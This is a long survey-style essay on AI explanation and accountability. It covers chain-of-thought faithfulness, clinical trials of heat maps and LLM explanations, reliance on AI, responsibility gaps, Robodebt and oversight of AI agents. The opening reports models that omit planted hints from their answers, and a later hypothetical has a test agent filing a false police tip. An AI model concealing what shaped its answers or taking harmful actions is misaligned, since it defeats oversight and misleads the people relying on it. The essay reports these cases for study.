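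Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer, and users such as doctors or patients may read only the answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs that the models had acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Users who read only that model's answers would never have learned of the hint, though a developer could usually have found it in the working text.

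Reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such cases on standard test questions and finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not fully. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time.

When a language model is asked to explain its own prediction, the explanation is even harder to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can change the prediction, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit such explanations. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to an auditor. If a model's reasoning mentions a stolen answer key four of every five times it uses one, an auditor who reads enough of the reasoning will find out.

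### Clinicians who saw the fault and followed the model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in the medical journal *JAMA* that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

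The clinicians judged the first two cases without AI, to establish how accurate they were alone. Six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

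| What clinicians saw | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, a difference small enough to be chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. The participants were younger than average and worked through an online survey, so the effect could be a different size in a real ward. But the maps made little difference even though they showed that the model was using the wrong part of the image. A doctor who sees a coloured patch over the ribs still has to work out for herself that the model has based its diagnosis on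 the patient's age.

Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this study among the more reliable in its field. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Only the improvement from the prediction was significant.

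Treatment decisions often have no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure only how much an explanation changes the decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients they had no help. For others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, or an AI's recommended doses, either alone or with a list of the facts about the patient that had most influenced the recommendation.

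The AI's recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no help, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without an explanation, and the doctors took about as long over a case either way. They rated the explanations' usefulness at around 2 out of 5 on average, and those who gave high ratings were no more likely to follow the explained advice. A hospital will therefore learn little about how an explanation tool affects prescriptions by asking its doctors whether they like it.

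Several doctors commented that the listed facts made no physiological sense to them. This is a problem for designers because one reason to use AI is that it may find patterns doctors don't know about, and a faithful explanation of such a pattern may well look wrong to a doctor.

### Relying on AI too much and too little

In experiments, overreliance usually means following an AI output that turns out to be wrong. Jessica objects that this counts some sensible decisions as errors. If a doctor correctly judges that a system is more likely to be right than she is, she should follow it, and she has not made a mistake when it is wrong. In a stricter sense, she over-relies on the system only if she could have known better.

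Reasonable trust in an AI can be hard to separate from over-reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Some trust was reasonable after ten correct suggestions. But when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were still correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, which suggests that the images contained enough information to reject many of the wrong suggestions.

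A more accurate AI can make people less careful. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) gathers several such experiments from outside medicine. In one, by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, spent less time on the candidates, and clicked on less of the material.

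People can also ignore good advice. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could change their answers after seeing the output of a system that was right 86% of the time. They earned extra money for correct answers. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

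Some doctors can use poor advice well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on six complicated sepsis decisions, a type on which the study's AI performed badly. Physicians who received its plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed them. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, advice can be useful because doctors argue with it, and less prescriptive advice may give them less to dispute.

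### Explanations in words

Most earlier medical studies used heat maps or lists of important inputs. Language models can instead give a doctor a fluent argument. Two trials published in 2026 found gains from these models, though the reasons for the gains need careful interpretation.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, by then an old model, which gave them a diagnosis without an explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

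Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only limited support to their conclusion that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did clearly better than those who saw the ranked list, who adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

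The model's accuracy also complicates the comparison. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That restriction also removed cases in which the help could have made the most difference, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

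In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied citations by building an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers with their sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

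What they did depended closely on whether they thought a source supported the assistant:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the bottom row, since a convincing citation led physicians to give up correct answers in 15 of 23 cases. The risk is real, but the physicians weren't necessarily careless. In the table's disagreements where a source seemed to support the assistant, the assistant was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so switching to its answer was usually the better choice. Where no source seemed to support it, the assistant was still right twice as often as the physician, yet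 the physicians mostly kept their own wrong answers. By that measure, their trust in the assistant was reasonable when a source seemed supportive and too low when none did. The comparison between columns isn't randomised, because the physicians decided which sources were supportive, and questions with misleadingly persuasive sources may have been harder.

Results are less encouraging when researchers plant errors in the AI's advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those given advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given sound advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare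 blood diseases, but that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

AI explanations may mislead patients more easily than doctors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, some written by language models, made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically. Experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. Fluent explanations are most dangerous to readers who don't know enough to spot the gaps in them, and in medicine those readers are usually patients.

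### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations have reduced overreliance in a few experiments. Buijsman cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and by de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which researchers tailored explanations to the task so that participants could check the output with less effort. The participants followed fewer wrong outputs and performed better overall. He also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those given bare answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it when its answers became worse.

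A little arithmetic shows why the effort of checking could matter so much. Let $p$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the loss from letting an error through, and $c$ the cost of a check that would catch it. Checking is worthwhile when

$p \times L > c$

Suppose a recruiter would do ten minutes of work to avoid one bad assessment. If the aid is wrong 25% of the time, checking each output is worthwhile as long as it takes no more than two and a half minutes. If the aid is wrong 15% of the time, the limit falls to a minute and a half. On this account, the recruiters with the better aid had a reason to make less effort, although they evidently cut back too far. An employer or hospital can raise $L$ by rewarding accuracy, and a designer can lower $c$ with an explanation that makes errors quick to find.

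The formula leaves out a lot, including laziness and overconfidence, but it fits the general pattern in the research. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that explanations alone don't reduce overreliance on AI and can increase it. Explanations help when people have to engage with them, when people gain from doing so, or when following the explanation is easier than doing the task.

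Most heat maps fail this last condition. A patch of colour on a lung shows the doctor where to look, but she must still read the X-ray to know whether the patient has pneumonia. A source can be easier to check, because she can read the cited paragraph of a guideline and see whether it supports the model's answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on it, while sources helped them to reject wrong answers. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. The dermatologists' experience only partly fits this. They were very good at rejecting wrong answers when the sources did not support them, but bad at it when a source seemed to support the error.

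Explanations may also help by making people reconsider their own judgement. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that some lay people reading radiology reports started with a wrong answer, saw a wrong prediction from the AI, and moved to the right answer after reading its explanation. Explaining a wrong prediction can be useful if the explanation gives the reader enough information to reach the right answer anyway.

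Buijsman questions whether the studies with disappointing results tested the effects of understanding. In several studies of attributions and counterfactuals, participants who received explanations were no better than others at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. Since someone who understands a system should be able to predict it at least roughly, he concludes that these explanations never produced understanding, and that the studies are therefore weak evidence about how real understanding would affect people's decisions.

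This is a fair reading of the studies that measured prediction, and it may also apply to the biased X-ray models, since a clinician who understood that the model was diagnosing pneumonia by age could have guessed its next mistake. But the reply doesn't support the tools hospitals can buy, such as heat maps, which have the same effect whether or not they count as real explanations. And if researchers dismiss every explanation that fails to improve decisions as not a real one, no experiment could count against explanations. They could avoid this by testing understanding separately, asking clinicians to predict a model's output for new patients and then checking whether those who predict well also catch more of its errors.

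Even faithful explanations may not help people catch a model's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which models meant to be interpretable sometimes made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. Those models needed no separate explanation method, so unfaithful explanations cannot have caused the problem.

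## What it takes to hold someone to account for an AI decision

Even if every output of an AI system came with a faithful explanation, there might be nobody who had to answer for those outputs. Accountability, the other half of explicability, is a relation between people or institutions, and scholars of government analysed it in detail long before they turned to AI.

### The actor and the forum

The word "accountability" has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 of them in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. People often use the word as praise for an organisation that behaves well. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) prefers a narrow definition that an outsider can check. Under it, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions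 and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a journalist, a parliament or a court. Suppose again that a hospital had used the pneumonia network and an asthmatic patient had died. If the hospital were accountable to a regulator, it would have to hand over its records and justify its decision to use the network. The regulator could ask why nobody had checked the scores of asthmatic patients, conclude that the hospital had been careless, and order it to stop using the network. If the hospital were free to ignore the questions, or if it could face no consequences for a bad answer, it would not be accountable in Bovens's sense.

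Consequences only have to be possible. They may be as informal as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, usually can't enforce anything, but a critical report can lead parliament to pressure a minister.

This definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. Publishing a model's error rates is transparency, which may give a forum evidence but doesn't require anyone to read the figures or ask about them. Consulting patients before buying a system gives them influence, but there is no conduct to justify yet. A manager who orders staff to stop using a system controls them without asking for an account.

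Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, apply Bovens's definition to AI and add three conditions. The actor must recognise the forum's authority, because otherwise its reports are favours. The forum must be able to question the actor from outside, since people who answer only to themselves are not accountable. And this scrutiny must limit how freely the actor uses the power that others have delegated to it. Novelli and colleagues then break accountability down into seven questions, which they illustrate with a bank that uses AI to assess loans:

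| Question | Answer in the loan example |
|---|---|
| In what context? | Lending |
| Who must answer? | The bank |
| To whom? | The customer |
| About what? | The algorithm that rates creditworthiness |
| By what standard? | The data must not be discriminatory |
| Through what process? | The customer asks for an explanation |
| With what result? | The bank may revise its decision |

When Floridi and Cowls introduced explicability, they summed up accountability in the question "who is responsible for the way it works?" That question covers only one row of the table. A bank could answer it by naming the head of its lending department, but the customer would still not know what standard the bank had to meet or how to complain.

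Governments also pursue different goals in the name of accountability. Novelli and colleagues list four: making actors comply with standards, having them report on their conduct, overseeing them, and enforcing consequences. Policy-makers tend to begin with standards when a technology is new. Accountability then becomes a quality a system is supposed to have, and people harmed by the system may have no procedure they can start.

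### Cause, blame, liability and the power to challenge

Suppose a clerk types 15 instead of 10 for the loan applicant's debts, and the bank refuses her. The clerk caused the refusal, but whether he deserves blame depends on whether he was careless or, say, had to enter 400 forms an hour. The bank might be legally liable even if nobody was careless, because the law sometimes imposes strict liability. The bank is accountable if it must explain the refusal to someone who can question the bank and act on its answer.

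Novelli and colleagues note that an organisation can be accountable under strict liability without being morally responsible, and that someone who is morally responsible may not have to answer to anyone in particular. Accountability also doesn't presuppose that the actor did anything wrong. A hospital that used a system sensibly but was unlucky should be able to show this, and the forum should accept it.

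Contestability adds the power to change the decision. A regulator could fine the bank for sloppy records without the applicant ever getting her loan. If she can contest the refusal, someone with the authority to reverse it has to look at her case again. Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible, and preventing it from happening again. A successful challenge might only correct the error in the applicant's case. Other customers would face the same risk if the clerk still had to enter 400 forms an hour.

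### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some harms done by learning machines, a fair investigation would find nobody responsible. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
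3. With a learning machine, neither of them can predict or control everything it does.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

Matthias gives the example of a system that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks that if it wrongly tells a healthy man he has cancer, we can't justly blame the programmer, who did the best he could. We also can't insist that an expert check every diagnosis, since the system exists for places without one. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

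Responsibility depends a lot on what exactly a person has to foresee. Nobody could have known that this particular man would get a false alarm, but the designers knew there would be false alarms and could have estimated how many. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic offers no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. This conclusion seems hasty, because people are often responsible for risks they knowingly take. If a clinic could have arranged a second test but started treatment based on the system's result alone, its patients could fairly blame it for the consequences.

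The argument is stronger for machines that keep learning after delivery, such as the lifts in Matthias's example, which adapt to the traffic in an office building. A manufacturer can't test behaviour that the machine hasn't learned yet. But the pneumonia network's weights would have stayed the same after training, so the hospital could have tested it on asthmatic patients for as long as it liked.

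In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that such gaps may exist but doubts that anyone has shown when they arise. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the dangers. If it injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted, she is still to blame, because she should have taken more care. So is someone who sends it out hoping it will hurt people. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved has acted with due care. But when an ordinary machine injures someone despite everyone's due care, we usually call that an accident and blame nobody. Defenders of the gap therefore need to find conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one.

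Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would not be much of a problem even if they existed. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is about what the words mean and doesn't help to identify an actual gap.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but there is no human whom anyone could blame. They argue that this definition contradicts itself, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. They may be right about their own definition, but Königs requires only that nobody is responsible and that the machine's autonomy explains why. Their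 argument doesn't rule out gaps of that kind.

Their other arguments are more useful in practice. Some harms are accidents, for which no one should be blamed. In other cases, people are to blame for an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he could have decided not to drive. In the same way, the engineers of a self-driving car may be to blame for a crash that happens far away and long after they finished their work.

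Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger is a control gap, an idea they introduced in *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023). A machine has a control gap if it controls its behaviour too poorly to keep the risk to others at an acceptable level. The people who design, build and regulate it have a duty to close the gap, for instance by improving the machine, giving a human control over it, or keeping drones away from built-up areas. An advantage of this approach is that a regulator can look for control gaps before anyone gets hurt.

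These replies make it doubtful that learning machines often leave nobody responsible, but the responsible person can still be hard to find. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the opacity of algorithms as an obstacle to knowing whom to blame, and say that the responsibility gap was meant to capture a deeper problem. For a dead patient's family, not knowing whom to blame may be the bigger problem. They may have good reason to think that someone was careless but no way to show whether it was the developer, the hospital or the doctor. For similar reasons, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

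Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several kinds of gap, including gaps in culpability and gaps in public accountability. A forum can demand an account without first finding a culprit. For example, a regulator can require a hospital to explain a death and change its practice even if everyone there took due care. So even if Matthias is right about some machines, someone may still be accountable for them.

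### Many hands

In large organisations it is often hard to tell who contributed what to a decision. This is known as the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI. Bovens describes how policies pass through committees whose members may leave before anyone notices that their ideas didn't work, so that an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He sets out four ways in which a forum can respond:

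- It can treat the organisation as a single actor. This is quick, because the forum doesn't have to work out which employee did what.
- It can start with the person at the top, who answers to the outside world and then questions the managers below. The person at the top may end up taking the blame for things that others did.
- It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation. Bovens thinks that this is usually unjust, except in small bodies such as cabinets.
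- It can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do. This is the fairest approach, but it requires the most evidence.

Opaque systems make the last approach particularly difficult. To judge each person fairly, a tribunal would need to know whether an error came from the data, the training, the choice of threshold or the way a doctor used the score. It needs much less of this information to hold the hospital as a whole to account. If AI systems remain opaque, forums have a practical reason to concentrate on organisations, and careless individuals may avoid being held to account as a result.

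Novelli and colleagues warn that when responsibility is spread over many people, none of them may feel obliged to prevent harm. They also describe the opposite danger, in which several forums with different expectations create too many procedures and make the process inefficient.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved many hands and a very simple rule. The government used it to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took her earnings over a longer period and spread them evenly:

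$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \dfrac{\text{yearly income}}{26}$

If a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half, her yearly income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. The rule averages this over 26 fortnights, so it treats her as earning $1,000 even in the fortnights when she earned nothing. The benefit in this invented example is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. While out of work she is entitled to the full $600, but on an income of $1,000 she would be entitled to only $600 − 0.5 × $900 = $150. The scheme would therefore calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bill her $5,850, when she owes nothing.

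The rule gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It gives the wrong answer for people whose earnings vary, which is common among those who claim benefits for part of a year. Anyone who knew the rule could have found this error by working through an example by hand.

Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of roughly $4,000 each. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at over 500,000.

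Many forums examined the Robodebt scheme, but it carried on. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled against income averaging in numerous cases, and oversight agencies held several inquiries. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, devoted part of its report to the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme, including the government's lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, describes the report's comments on the last two as "damning".

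In these years contestability worked to some extent, but accountability did not. People who appealed could get a tribunal to reject the averaging in their own case. The government could keep losing appeals, though, and still send debt notices to everyone else, most of whom presumably didn't know that others had won.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, and that the prime minister apologised in June that year. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act, and it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving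 debt notices.

The commission made 57 recommendations. In a sealed chapter, it recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In September 2026, victims were still waiting for some remedies, and the government was preparing a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

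An intelligible rule therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will soon have to answer for it. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents to establish how the scheme came about, who was behind it and how they dealt with warnings. It couldn't have learned any of that from the formula or from any of the methods for making models interpretable.

Intelligibility still helped, because tribunal members could see what was wrong with averaging and say so. If a neural network had calculated the debts, a woman who owed nothing could still have shown her payslips, but she and the tribunal would have found it much harder to discover that thousands of other debts contained the same mistake.

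Robodebt also shows that an accurate explanation of a calculation may not justify the decision. A notice could have described the averaging perfectly, and the debt would still have been unlawful. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) present a tool that tests for this problem in California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the eligibility rules into logical constraints, and a second program checks whether the reasons in an official notice are consistent with them. They tested notices from 50 cases that had gone to appeal and report that the tool detected violations even in explanations that seemed reasonable to human readers. A failed check means the notice doesn't justify the decision, though the decision itself may be correct. Such a tool would help a forum that was willing to act, but Australia's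 tribunal had already identified Robodebt's legal problem without one.

### AI agents that act in many steps

Robodebt applied one rule again and again. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of different actions, such as opening websites, running programs and filling in forms, and it decides on many of them as it goes along. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going seriously wrong, independently of the others, a task with 200 steps has a chance of

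$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$

of including at least one serious error. The person who sets the task can't know which step will fail, but she can know that failures will be fairly common. As with Matthias's cancer test, that is enough to make her responsible for taking precautions.

The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international report on priorities for AI safety research, includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It lists auditability under design and development, and legibility under operation and monitoring. In the ordinary sense of these words, an agent is auditable if its records allow an investigator to reconstruct what it did, and legible if a person can follow what it is doing and why. A complete log of 50,000 actions might satisfy an investigator with a month to study it, but it would be useless to a nurse who has to decide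 within a minute whether to stop the agent.

A forum also needs to know whose agent it was. Another of the ten principles is traceable identity, and the report recommends infrastructure for identifying agents so that people can trace their actions. Bengio and colleagues note that developers, deployers, cloud companies and open source projects share the work of managing agents, and that none of them can ensure safety alone. This is the problem of many hands again, made harder because some of the contributors may be software. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and the report warns that human operators may struggle to understand the resulting oversight system.

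An account of what an agent did can also come late. Suppose an AI company tests an agent on the live internet, and the agent submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The police mark the tip as spam. Two months later, someone at the company finds the false tip in the logs and tells the police.

At that point the police can act as a forum. They can ask why the agent had access to their website, and they can criticise the company in public, which would count as a mild consequence in Bovens's sense. The logs made the agent auditable, but nobody read them for two months, and until then the police could hardly demand an explanation because they had no way of knowing whom to ask. If the tip had included the company's name, they could have asked the same day. A false entry in a patient's medical record could do far more harm in two months than a false tip that ends up as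 spam.

Agents might one day give accounts themselves. Cranefield and Oren want to design agents that recognise when they owe an explanation, keep the information it requires, answer questions and change their behaviour afterwards. This could make investigations much faster. But the experiments with planted hints found that language models often don't mention what influenced their answers, so an investigator would have to check an agent's account against independent records. An agent also can't pay compensation or lose its licence to practise. If a hospital's agent cancelled the wrong patient's operation, its explanation could be useful evidence, but the patient would still need the hospital to answer for the mistake.

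## Whether explicability is an ethical principle in its own right

Floridi and his co-authors argue for explicability by showing how much the four principles of medical ethics depend on it. Several philosophers think that this argument defeats itself. If people need explanations only in order to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly, then the four principles already demand explanations and a fifth adds nothing. Their reductionist argument runs as follows:

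1. An ethical principle is a norm of the most general kind, with an end of its own.
2. Explicability matters only because it helps people fulfil the other four principles.
3. Therefore explicability is not an ethical principle.

Reductionists still want doctors to explain what they do with AI. They disagree with Floridi about where the duty to explain comes from.

### Why radiologists want explanations

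In *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) examined the second premise in a branch of medicine that already used a lot of AI. US regulators had by then cleared more than 80 radiology algorithms. Ursin and his co-authors collected seven white papers that associations of radiologists and radiographers had published between 2018 and 2020, and looked at why the associations wanted AI to be understandable.

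All seven gave the opacity of AI systems as a reason, but their other reasons varied. The French radiologists wrote that doctors have to justify a diagnosis, so a doctor who can't explain an algorithm's result to her patient must not use it, even as a second opinion. One of the Canadian papers cited the risk of a public backlash. None of the seven cited a framework with five principles. The European Society of Radiology adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics.

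Ursin and colleagues then derive the duties to explain from the four existing principles:

- Beneficence and non-maleficence require doctors to make sure that an AI's results benefit the patient. Doctors can therefore insist that developers build systems whose results they can check and explain.
- Respect for autonomy requires informed consent, which a patient can't give without understanding what the doctor proposes. Even a patient with an untreatable condition may want to know how the doctors assessed it.
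- Justice requires doctors to give patients similar opportunities to have their doubts answered. Anyone who denies a patient care that she could reasonably expect owes her a justification.

Ursin and colleagues also worry that a longer list would dilute each principle and make it harder to follow how the principles interact. A list of $n$ principles has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could conflict, which supports the second worry. Four principles have 6 such pairs, five have 10, and the 16 that nuclear medicine specialists proposed for AI have 120.

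They accept that some patients value a correct procedure for its own sake, so their results don't quite support the second premise as stated. But they argue that autonomy and justice cover this value too. The premise should therefore say that the other four principles cover everything that makes explicability matter.

### Explanation as a condition of knowledge

Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2022), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, reach the same conclusion by analysing what a principle is. For Beauchamp and Childress, a principle is a general norm for guiding and judging conduct. "Do no harm" is such a norm, and a doctor may need to understand her tools in order to follow it. Cortese and colleagues call explainability an epistemic requirement, a condition about knowledge that people sometimes have to meet before they can fulfil a principle. For example,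 all theories of justice accept Aristotle's rule that equals must be treated equally, and a hospital may have to find out how its network ranks patients in order to obey this rule.

Explainability is required only sometimes. Cortese and colleagues imagine an opaque program that optimises traffic lights, whose benefits clearly outweigh any possible harm. They find it hard to say whether its opacity would be any reason to reject it. A true principle always carries some weight, even when other considerations outweigh it, but explainability may carry none in this case.

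They admit that few cases are so clear. Suppose a program moves the most urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. It can do harm even though the radiologist will eventually read every scan. If it underestimates how ill the members of some group are, those patients will wait longer than they should, and perhaps nobody will notice.

Cortese and colleagues also point out that Floridi once held a similar view. In 2009 he and Turilli wrote that transparency was a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle, meaning that it can enable or impair other ethical practices.

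The reductionists' test may exclude too much. As Cortese and colleagues mention, the Belmont Report, a US document on research ethics from the late 1970s, had only three principles. It treated avoiding harm as part of beneficence, while Beauchamp and Childress made avoiding harm a separate principle, non-maleficence. If reductionists reject any principle that another one covers, they may have to reject non-maleficence too.

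An epistemic requirement also covers only the intelligibility half of explicability, not accountability. If the hospital with the opaque cancer network abolished the post of the radiologist who answers for it, patients would lose more than information, because nobody would have to justify the network's use or correct its errors. A reductionist therefore has to derive accountability directly from one of the four principles, and justice is the obvious candidate.

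### A principle about other principles

In a 2023 defence of the fifth principle, Adams accepts that explicability serves the other four but disputes the first premise. In the early versions of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, the four principles occupied a middle level between moral theories and practical decisions, although Beauchamp once wrote that the two of them used "principles" for the most general standards of conduct. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about what makes an action right, but both can accept that doctors should respect their patients' choices. A hospital ethics committee can therefore use that principle without settling the deeper dispute. Beauchamp and Childress only later derived their principles from a common morality that all serious people share.

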